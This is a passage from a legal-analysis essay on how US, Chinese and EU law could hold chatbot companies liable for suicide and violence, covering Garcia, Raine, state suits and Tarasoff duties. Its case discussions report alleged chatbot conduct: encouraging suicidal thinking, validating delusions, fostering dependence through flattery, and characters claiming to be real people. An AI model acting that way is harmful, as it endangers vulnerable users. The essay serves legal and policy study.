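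California and Oregon also preserve duties under other laws, so a company that follows its protocol can still be sued there for negligence. If a company breaches the statute, a plaintiff could try to use the breach as evidence of negligence. Idaho forbids this use, because its act may not "support a private right of action under any other law."

### Federal preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds from states with burdensome rules, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. An executive order cannot preempt state law the way an act of Congress can, so this one did not by itself cancel any of the seven statutes.

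The task force can argue that state laws burden interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. The commerce argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's pork rules in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The order also called for officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws but not child safety protections. If Congress followed that plan, the rules for minors would be more likely to survive than New York's notices to adults.

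### China's rules

China has proposed a much more demanding crisis protocol. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Minors and elderly people had to register a guardian or emergency contact. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* adds that the draft required providers to notify guardians or emergency contacts promptly when users expressed suicidal intent.

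Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law whom Carnegie cites, objected that a stranger who suddenly appears in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. Staffing would also be a problem. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Giving each of them 20 minutes with a human would take 10,000 full-time workers.

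Latham & Watkins reports that five agencies published the final measures on April 10, 2026, and the measures took effect on July 15. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuing emotional interaction with the public, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reports that platforms must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use. It describes the duty to intervene only in general terms, so it is unsafe to assume that Chinese companies must now follow the draft's clause on human takeover. Even so, the general duty seems to require more than giving users a phone number.

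The final measures exclude task-oriented AI, such as tools for customer service, office work, education and research. A general-purpose chatbot that people use for both work and comfort would raise much the same dispute in China as in New York.

### What companies do about self-harm

Some companies already go further than the American statutes require. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, which let parents link their account to a teenager's. If software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert the parent. OpenAI has said it may contact the authorities if the danger is imminent and it cannot reach a parent. It also lets adults name a trusted contact, whom it may notify after a similar review without sharing the conversation.

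An alert to someone who knows the user could do more than a referral that the user ignores. But it reaches a parent only if the family has linked the accounts, and a trusted contact only if the user has one to name. It also removes the secrecy that draws some people to chatbots, and teenagers who have told nobody else might stop confiding if a parent could find out. The alert could also make things worse for a teenager whose distress comes from a parent.

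Anthropic, which requires users of its Claude app to be adults, uses a lighter measure. Its software scans for signs of suicide risk and, when it finds them, shows a banner directing the person to a helpline or other human support.

### Whether reminders change behavior

Telling people they are talking to a machine can change what they do if they did not already know. In a study of sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company, Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) found that disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80%. ChatGPT users already know they are talking to a machine, and some confide in it for that reason, so a notice gives them no new information.

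People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues (2022) analyzed posts by users of the companion chatbot Replika and found that some felt responsible for its emotional needs although they knew it was a program. Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have since argued that repeated reminders might deepen the distress of isolated users by stressing that their confidant is not real. A milder version of this worry has some experimental support. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that labeling a reply as AI reduced the effect.

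The wording of a chatbot's ordinary messages may matter more than the disclosure notice. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus told Washington legislators that a notice every three hours could not counter a chatbot that constantly refers to itself as "I". Pincus offered no experiment to support this, but someone might read hundreds of warm, first-person sentences between two notices.

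### Whether referrals lead people to help

The best evidence on referrals comes from a randomized trial on Koko, an online peer support service. Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock (2019) studied users after software identified their posts as signs of a crisis. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the crisis services Koko showed them. Many of the others said they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

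Some users also received a short automated exchange that asked what was stopping them from using crisis services and responded to their answer. Among those who answered a follow-up a few hours later, this group reported using crisis services 23% more often than the group that received only the referral. Fewer than half of the participants answered the follow-up, and the trial did not measure suicide attempts. The result still suggests that requiring only a phone number is a weak form of the duty, and that Oregon was right to require more when the person keeps talking.

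### Complying while the conversation stays harmful

A company can show every required notice and still run a chatbot that harms people. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege in a suit against OpenAI that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI has answered that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times over the same months. Both claims could be true, in which case a law that required only referrals would not have made the conversations safe.

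OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. It wrote that ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but much later give an answer that its rules forbid. Anthropic's published tests from December 2025 show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer simulated conversations and 70% of tests in which it continued real conversations begun by older models. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.5, but a regulator who checks compliance by typing one message would still be using the easiest of these tests.

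Oregon and Washington partly address this problem by requiring protocols to cover both referrals and content that encourages self-harm. Washington requires "reasonable measures", so a company could comply even if some harmful replies got through. Oregon requires a protocol that "prevents" such content, so a plaintiff could argue that a single reply encouraging self-harm proves the protocol inadequate. Neither rule would apply if Mara's chatbot merely told her every night that her friends did not understand her.

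None of the protocols that these seven states require covers her threat against Daniel, either. The New York Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), an earlier bill, would have required a protocol for physical harm to others, but the enacted law omits that requirement.

Before passing SB 243, California dropped requirements that would have helped detect harmful conversations. An earlier version, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required regular independent audits and an annual count of the times a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The enacted law requires companies to count only the crisis referrals they issue. A company could therefore present a high number of referrals as a sign of diligence even if its chatbot had helped cause the crises.

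## The view that companies should answer for harmful design

A carmaker has to design safe brakes even though it has no special relationship with its drivers. On this view, a chatbot company likewise owes users reasonable care in deciding how its product talks, what it remembers and when it stops. A court then doesn't have to decide whether the chatbot resembles a therapist or a coach.

This approach treats the harm as something the company did. Mara would claim that the company built a product that agreed with her every night for two months, not that it failed to rescue her. The company could then rely much less on *Nally*, which concerned a failure to act. Showing her a crisis line would not end the case either, because a jury could still find that a chatbot is badly designed if it gives her the number and then resumes encouraging her.

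A plaintiff can sue under product liability as well as negligence. A company that sells a defective product can be liable even if it took care, so the plaintiff has to prove a defect rather than carelessness. For design defects the difference is often small, because courts usually decide whether a design is defective by asking whether the company could have built something safer.

### How a plaintiff proves a defect

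Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed this test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). Mara would argue that nobody expects a program they use for email to tell them to stop taking an antidepressant. The company would answer that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. A weakness of the test is that it can excuse familiar dangers, because once people learn that chatbots flatter them, a flattering chatbot meets their expectations.

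Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if the company could have made the product safer without unreasonable expense or loss of usefulness. The American Law Institute's third Restatement requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they may use either the risk-utility test or the consumer-expectations test, and once they show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. But *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limited the consumer-expectations test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. AI counselors may or may not qualify, because jurors know what a conversation is like but few know how developers train a model to hold one.

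A failure-to-warn claim requires proof that a proper warning would have changed what happened. In Florida, a plaintiff who didn't read a product's warning, or who already knew of the danger, generally loses on this point. If the company had warned Mara that its chatbot tends to agree with users, but only in terms of use that she never opened, she would have to argue that the warning was too hard to find to be adequate. Even a prominent warning does not excuse the company for a danger that it could reasonably have removed by changing the design.

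### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, 100,000 people a year have long conversations about suicide with a chatbot, and 100 of them die by suicide. The company is considering two safeguards. With the first, the chatbot ends the conversation and shows a crisis line. With the second, it keeps talking but stops agreeing, asks what would help the person stay safe, and offers to connect them to a counselor. Both safeguards sometimes interrupt novelists, nurses and grieving relatives by mistake. The example values each life at $10 million.

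| | End the conversation | Redirect it |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 20 ($200 million) | 15 ($150 million) |
| Deaths caused by cutting off or changing a conversation that was keeping someone safe | 12 ($120 million) | 2 ($20 million) |
| Engineering and staff | $10 million | $25 million |
| Harmless conversations interrupted | $20 million | $5 million |
| Net benefit | $50 million | $100 million |

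Either safeguard is better than nothing, so a company with neither would probably lose under this test. Ending the conversation prevents more deaths, but redirecting it saves a net 13 people, compared with 8 for ending it.

The result depends most on how many deaths a safeguard causes, which is also the hardest figure to measure. If ending conversations caused 18 deaths instead of 12, the costs of that safeguard would exceed its benefits by $10 million, and the company could defend its decision not to adopt it. If the evidence could not show which figure was right, a plaintiff who had proposed only this safeguard would probably lose under the Restatement, which requires her to prove that her alternative is better. In California, that uncertainty would count against the company.

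### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations, many of them romantic or sexual, with Character.AI's characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) ruled on May 21 that most of her claims could proceed. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling decided only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

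The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Garcia conceded that they never had physical custody of him, and Judge Anne Conway found that Garcia had cited no authority for basing a duty on the company's control of its app. Conway still found a duty under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), which requires anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others to reduce the risk or take precautions against it. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the app's dangers when they released it. The court therefore accepted the central claim of the design view without treating the company as a counselor. But *McCain* states a broad rule of Florida law, and other states' courts may require more.

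The company also argued that Character.AI was a service. Conway treated it as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from the app's design rather than from ideas expressed in it. Her examples of design choices included the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms. At that stage, she declined to hold that the characters' output was speech.

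Conway let the warning claim proceed because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers. Conway also let her pursue a claim that the company deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Rinkerman (2026) notes in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* that Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early. In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The settlement ended the case before a jury could test the allegations or an appeals court could review the ruling on duty.

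### Where design ends and speech begins

Conway's distinction between an app's design and its ideas comes from older cases about books and games. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one.

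The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot because its design produces its words. A missing age check is clearly a design choice. Advice to stop an antidepressant looks like information, as in the mushroom guide, but if the model gives it because training rewarded agreeable answers, the design is also at fault. Mara's lawyer would therefore do better to challenge the model's general tendency to agree than any single sentence. The lawyer can also point out that Putnam only published someone else's book, while the company in Mara's case built the system that wrote the answer.

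Character Technologies argued that courts consistently dismiss suits over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, published a commentary agreeing that extensive precedent supports this. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope, or may encourage enough suits to destroy the AI industry. The precedents are a serious obstacle for plaintiffs, but most concern works that were the same for every reader. Mara's chatbot wrote its replies for her alone and could have responded differently when she mentioned suicide.

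### *Raine* and the coordinated California cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for design defect, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. They allege that the company's software flagged hundreds of their son's messages about self-harm while ChatGPT continued the conversation. Among other changes, they want the court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT end conversations about methods of self-harm, much like the first safeguard in the example above.

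OpenAI points out that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also argues that he broke its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also contends that he had thought about suicide for years before he used the product.

OpenAI's argument about its terms of use is the weaker part of its defense. A product generally has to be reasonably safe for foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, and OpenAI's estimate of how many users show suicidal intent makes this misuse easy to foresee. Minors can also cancel most contracts. The referrals are better evidence for the company because they suggest that the design included a working safeguard. Whether that safeguard was adequate depends on what else ChatGPT wrote.

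In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy brought together in San Francisco *Raine* and 11 other suits against OpenAI, as Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father opposed it. Murphy paused the cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a trial judge took over, so the order did not address whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

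In the petition that led to the order, the plaintiffs' lawyers blame features that would also be selling points: memory for personal details, humanlike warmth, agreement with the user's feelings, prompts to keep talking, and constant availability. They allege that these features fostered dependence and could displace human relationships. Many of the suits concern GPT-4o, a model known for flattery.

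Parents of teenagers are a minority of the plaintiffs. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight suits that the petition discusses are over deaths, and the plaintiffs in the other three allege psychological harm. Three of the five people who died were adults, the oldest aged 48. The proceeding is likely to grow. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

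### Suits over delusions

In other suits, families allege that a chatbot reinforced an adult's delusions. Jonathan Gavalas, 36, died by suicide after about two months of conversations with Google's chatbot, Gemini. His father sued Google in March 2026 for wrongful death and product liability, alleging that Gemini had drawn his son into imagined missions, one potentially violent (O'Brien, 2026). Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The notices and referrals that several states now require would therefore add little to what Google says Gemini already did.

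The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg sued OpenAI in federal court in December 2025. Soelberg had killed his mother and then himself, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. His mother's estate has a separate suit in the California proceeding. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because of that suit.

Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death by encouraging delusions was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused her son's suicide that way (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He decided only that both cases could continue, but his reasoning suggests that each estate will have to prove causation separately, even though the two deaths followed from the same conversations.

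### The objection that suicide has many causes

Companies can argue that a person who dies by suicide has usually been ill, isolated or in distress for reasons that have nothing to do with software. Sewell Setzer had received diagnoses of anxiety and a mood disorder, and his therapist, who did not know he used Character.AI, blamed social media. Also, when hundreds of millions of people use a product, some will die by suicide soon after a conversation that had no effect on them.

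A defect need not be the only cause of a death for a company to be liable. A plaintiff usually has to show that the death would not have happened without the defect, while California courts ask whether the defect was a substantial factor. The older rule that suicide is an independent act fits badly with these claims, because the risk of suicide is the reason the plaintiffs call the design defective. If a company should have guarded against that risk, it cannot easily argue that the death was too remote.

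Proving the connection in an individual case is much harder. In the worked example, redirecting conversations would prevent 15 of 100 deaths. A jury could find that the company should have added this safeguard, but each family would have to show that it would more likely than not have saved their relative, and the statistical chance of that is only 15%. On the statistics alone, every family would lose, even though the defect had caused 15 of the deaths. Many states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival when a doctor has been careless, but courts have been reluctant to extend that rule beyond medicine.

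Transcripts can improve a family's chance of winning. A conversation in which the user hesitates and the chatbot argues against getting help is much stronger evidence than a statistical average. A record of someone who had already decided on suicide, told nobody else and mentioned it to the chatbot once would favor the company. Juries in many states can also reduce an award to reflect other people's share of the blame. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt particular claims, but it does little to justify excusing companies from designing with suicidal users in mind.

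### Suits by the states and the federal inquiry

State attorneys general can avoid much of this difficulty because a state suing a company for deceiving consumers does not usually have to prove that the product caused a particular death. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14 with eight separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages.

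According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states' main charge is that OpenAI made false claims about safety, including in its app's age ratings. The states allege that ChatGPT failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice, and encouraged delusions. They also describe its flattery and imitation of human emotion as ways of building dependence, and accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026).

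Texas has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law. It alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

Oregon sued OpenAI for $2.035 billion on November 17, accusing it of endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety (Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026)). The suit does not depend on the state's new chatbot law, which only injured users can enforce. The state wants stronger safeguards and compensation for Oregonians, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

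The states have a recent success to build on. Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety on its social media services (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The sums at stake could change a company's design decisions even if no family ever wins at trial.

Deception claims also have an advantage under the First Amendment, which does not protect misleading advertising. But a company can reduce its exposure to them by promising less. If OpenAI stopped describing ChatGPT as safe without changing the product, much of the deception case against its future conduct would disappear, whereas a design claim would be harder to avoid.

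The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how chatbots might harm children and teenagers. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor their products. The inquiry does not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the FTC can use what it learns in later cases.

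### Writing the duty into statute

Lawsuits take years and may produce different answers in different states. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that the prospect of judges setting standards case by case could push Congress to act. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law for unreasonable design or inadequate warnings. The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, which took up much of the argument in *Garcia*, but a jury would still have to decide what reasonable design means for a chatbot.

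Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that other senators from both parties have proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI. But they were responding to cyberattacks by AI agents.

California's legislature passed a stricter rule for children, AB 1064, which would have prohibited companies from offering them a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, fearing that it would amount to a ban on minors' use of such products. That fear was reasonable, because any model that can discuss suicide might foreseeably produce a harmful response. A duty of reasonable care is less strict, since a company can meet it even if its product sometimes fails.

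The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and covers medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. A European in Mara's position could therefore have an easier case than an American, though she would still need evidence that her relapse was more than a coincidence.

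### When one company trains the model and another sells the product

Suppose Mara's chatbot were instead a "wellness companion" from a small firm that rents its model from a large developer. If the firm instructed the model never to let a user leave, the firm would have created the defect. If the model flatters people in every product built on it, the developer is the more natural defendant. Often the fault will come from combining the model with the firm's product, as when a model that behaves well in short conversations behaves badly after the firm adds months of memory.

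Courts have rules for component suppliers because manufacturers often buy parts from other companies, as carmakers do with tires. A supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it played a substantial part in fitting the component into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that engineers first built Character.AI's underlying model at Google, and that Google supplied Character Technologies with technology and computing services tailored to its needs. Judge Conway held that these allegations were enough for Garcia to proceed against Google as a component maker. She also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies, which would require proof that Google actually knew the product was defective.

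Ordinary cloud hosting would not make a company liable for helping in this way. A developer that rents the same model to thousands of firms on standard terms falls somewhere in between. It may know nothing about the wellness companion, but its model generates every sentence Mara reads, so it is more like the tire maker than the car factory's landlord.

The developer's contract may require the small firm to add safeguards and to cover the developer's losses if someone sues. Such terms determine which company bears the cost, but they cannot take away the claim of a user who never agreed to them. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still contest causation and foreseeability.

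The division of blame matters most when the deployer cannot pay. A jury might award a family $10 million and assign 70% of the fault to a bankrupt deployer and 30% to the developer. In Florida, where each defendant generally pays only its own share, the family could collect $3 million from the developer and little or nothing from the deployer. Under joint liability, it could collect the full $10 million from the developer. Garcia alleged that the deal under which the founders returned to Google had left behind "a shell of a company". If so, a plaintiff would have good reason to want Google in the case.

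Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Such a developer is harder to hold liable because it cannot see Mara's conversations or withdraw a dangerous version, and someone else may have trained the safeguards out of the model before she used it. In *Garcia*, Conway reasoned that Google would not count as a supplier merely because Character Technologies had used similar technology that Google had made public. But published weights are closer to a finished component than a published method is, so a developer that released a model with a known tendency to encourage suicidal users could not rely on that reasoning with much confidence.

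The European directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects and cannot recover the loss from the volunteers who wrote it. A firm that turned a free model into a counseling app would therefore be wise to test the model as if the firm had trained it.

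## The view that companies must act when a user threatens serious harm

On this view, a company that learns of a serious threat must take reasonable steps to protect the person in danger, as therapists in many American states must. Suppose Mara confides in a chatbot and writes that she wants to hurt Daniel, who has never used it. A better design might have kept her from making the threat, but Daniel now needs someone to act on it. The company would owe this duty even if its chatbot had answered Mara perfectly.

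Mara may have told nobody else, and calling the police is a small burden on the company compared with Daniel's life. The legal argument is harder to make because Mara would be the one who hurt him. The common law rarely holds anyone liable for failing to stop another person from doing harm, and therapists are the best-known exception.

### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

The exception comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). A trial judge had dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, so the higher court took the plaintiffs' allegations as true.

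In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be committed for observation, and Moore asked the campus police to help. Officers detained Poddar, thought he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her.

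Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and directed that nobody try to detain Poddar. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share an apartment with him near her home. On October 27, soon after she returned, Poddar killed her.

### How the court found a duty

Justice Mathew Tobriner, writing for four of the seven justices, began with the general principle that people must take ordinary care not to endanger others. Under the common law, people have a duty to control a dangerous person, or to warn someone about that person, only if they have a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim. Moore had no relationship with Tarasoff, but Poddar was his patient, and Tobriner held that this was enough.

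That extended the law, because in the earlier California cases the defendant had a relationship with both the dangerous person and the victim. Tobriner relied partly on decisions from other states that held doctors liable to people who caught a disease from a patient, if the doctor had carelessly missed the disease or failed to warn the family.

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional groups objected that therapists are wrong more often than right when they predict violence. Tobriner answered that the law requires therapists only to show the skill of a reasonable member of their profession, and that these therapists had in fact predicted the killing. He thought that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. He also held that therapists must break confidentiality when necessary to avert danger to others, but should do so discreetly and reveal only what is needed.

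The court described the duty as using reasonable care to protect the victim. Depending on the case, a therapist might have to warn the victim, call the police or take some other step. Moore had called the police, but the parents could still sue because no one had warned their daughter. They could not sue the therapists for failing to confine Poddar, because a state statute gave public employees immunity for such decisions.

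People seldom mention the court's ruling on the campus police, but it may matter more to AI companies. The parents had also sued the police, who knew about the threat and had briefly held Poddar. The court found that the officers had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff, and therefore no duty to warn her. A chatbot company would much rather have courts treat it like those officers than like Moore.

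### The objections inside the court

Justice Stanley Mosk agreed that the suit could continue, but only because the therapists had actually predicted violence. He would have dropped the rule that therapists are also liable when they should have predicted it. He thought a professional standard for predicting violence made no sense if the profession had no reliable way to predict it.

Justice William Clark, joined by Justice Marshall McComb, dissented. Clark argued that the legislature had decided the matter in a statute that kept patients' records confidential with narrow exceptions, none of which covered a warning to Tarasoff. He also argued that the duty would cause more violence than it prevented. He predicted that potentially violent people would avoid therapy if therapists might report them, and that those who came would hide the thoughts they most needed to discuss. Treatment would fail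 once a therapist had broken a patient's trust, and therapists afraid of lawsuits would commit harmless patients to hospitals.

Clark's argument about confidentiality applies fairly well to chatbots, because some users choose them for their secrecy. His argument about lost treatment is weaker for chatbots, because nobody has shown that a general-purpose chatbot treats violent people successfully.

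### What legislatures and other courts did next

In 1985, California's legislature narrowed the duty by making a therapist liable only if a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, which is close to what Mosk had wanted. An appeals court held in *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004) that a threat also counts if a member of the patient's family tells the therapist about it. The legislature amended the statute in 2013 to make clear that the duty is to protect. A therapist meets it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

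*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to disclose a threat but do not require it, and four that recognize neither rule. In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), a patient told his psychiatrist that he wanted to kill his stepfather, and later killed him. The Texas Supreme Court refused to hold the psychiatrist liable for not warning the family, because state law allowed disclosure to the police or medical staff but did not require it.

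Courts also disagree about threats that name no one. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a boy in custody had said he would kill a young child in his neighborhood if released. The county released him to his mother without warning anyone, and within a day he killed a five-year-old. California's highest court found that the county had no duty to warn, because the threat covered every child in the area and a general warning would have done little good.

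Washington has a wider rule. In 2010, Jan DeMeerleer killed his former girlfriend, one of her sons, and then himself. Over several years he had told his psychiatrist about suicidal and homicidal thoughts. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), Washington's Supreme Court held that a mental health professional must take reasonable care to protect anyone whom a patient foreseeably endangers. A jury could decide whether DeMeerleer's victims were foreseeable, even though he had not named them as targets.

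### Patients who threaten only themselves

A therapist's duty toward a suicidal patient is instead part of the ordinary duty to treat the patient competently, which may require asking about suicide plans, arranging closer supervision or sending the patient to a hospital.

In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), parents sued a psychiatrist for not telling them that their daughter was suicidal before she killed herself. A California appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to suicide, reasoning that the duty to warn existed to prevent violence against others. It accepted that a psychiatrist could still be liable for poor treatment, although these parents had sued too late. *Tarasoff* therefore gives little support for requiring a company to call Mara's family after her message in the sixth week. A plaintiff would have to argue that the company owed Mara herself some duty of care, and *Nally* makes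 that hard to establish against a defendant that has no patient.

### Whether the company has a special relationship

Mara is a customer whom no employee has met, whereas Poddar was Moore's patient, but courts can recognize new kinds of special relationships. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), California's highest court recognized one between universities and their students. A student whom staff knew to be having delusions had stabbed a classmate in a laboratory. The court stressed that students depend on the university for safety in the classroom and that the university controls the classroom.

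Mara depends on the chatbot in some sense, and the company can close her account. But the court also said that special relationships have boundaries and cover a limited group of people. A company's hundreds of millions of users would be hard to describe that way. It could be easier to argue that the company has a special relationship only with users who confide in the chatbot as they would in a therapist, but then the company would have to work out who they are.

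Foreseeability is unlikely to make up for a missing relationship. Tobriner had left open whether it could be enough by itself, but in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) the same court held that policy factors like foreseeability can limit a duty to protect but not create one.

Plaintiffs do not have to show a special relationship if the chatbot itself encouraged Mara to hurt Daniel, but that claim would not help Daniel if there was nothing wrong with the chatbot's answers.

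### What the company knows

Moore heard Poddar's threat himself. A company can "know" about Mara's threat in several weaker ways: her message is stored on its servers, its software has flagged the message, and an employee may eventually read it. If storing a message counted as knowing about it, a company would be responsible for everything its users type. It would be more reasonable to count a flag as knowledge, but software also flags novelists and people quoting song lyrics.

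A duty that begins only when an employee reads the message is the easiest to defend, because someone at the company has by then exercised judgment. In Mara's case nobody has read the message yet, so the company would owe Daniel nothing, however long the flag went unreviewed. A court could fix this by asking whether the company reviewed its flags within a reasonable time, but it would then be setting standards for the whole monitoring system.

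### Prediction and the named victim

Under *Tarasoff*, courts judge a therapist by the standards of other therapists. Content reviewers have no comparable profession, so a court would have to build a standard from companies' internal rules and expert testimony, or follow Mosk and impose a duty only where reviewers had actually concluded that someone was dangerous. Mosk's rule suits companies better, but it would reward reviewers for not writing down a conclusion. How accurately anyone can judge whether a chatbot user is dangerous is a separate factual question.

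Mara's message easily passes the identifiable-victim test because it gives Daniel's full name. Many other threats would fail it. For example, a user who writes about attacking a school without saying which one or when has identified no one the company could warn. *Thompson* would count against a duty to warn in that case, but its reasoning is less persuasive against a duty to report the threat to the police, who can find out more about the user.

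### What the company would have to do

If California's rule for therapists applied, the company would have to make reasonable efforts to notify both Daniel and the police. It has his name but may not have his address, so it could easily frighten another man with the same name. It also may not know which police force to call, since an account can contain little more than an email address and an approximate location.

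Depending on the state, therapists may see the patient more often, change the treatment or arrange a hospital stay instead of warning anyone. The company can change how the chatbot responds, close the account or report Mara. Closing the account may be the least useful of these because, although it ends any encouragement from the chatbot, the company can no longer see her messages and she can open a new account. The best reading of the duty would probably require a trained person to review the threat promptly and, if it appeared serious, tell the police, who would then have to find Daniel.

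### A narrow duty for flagged and reviewed threats

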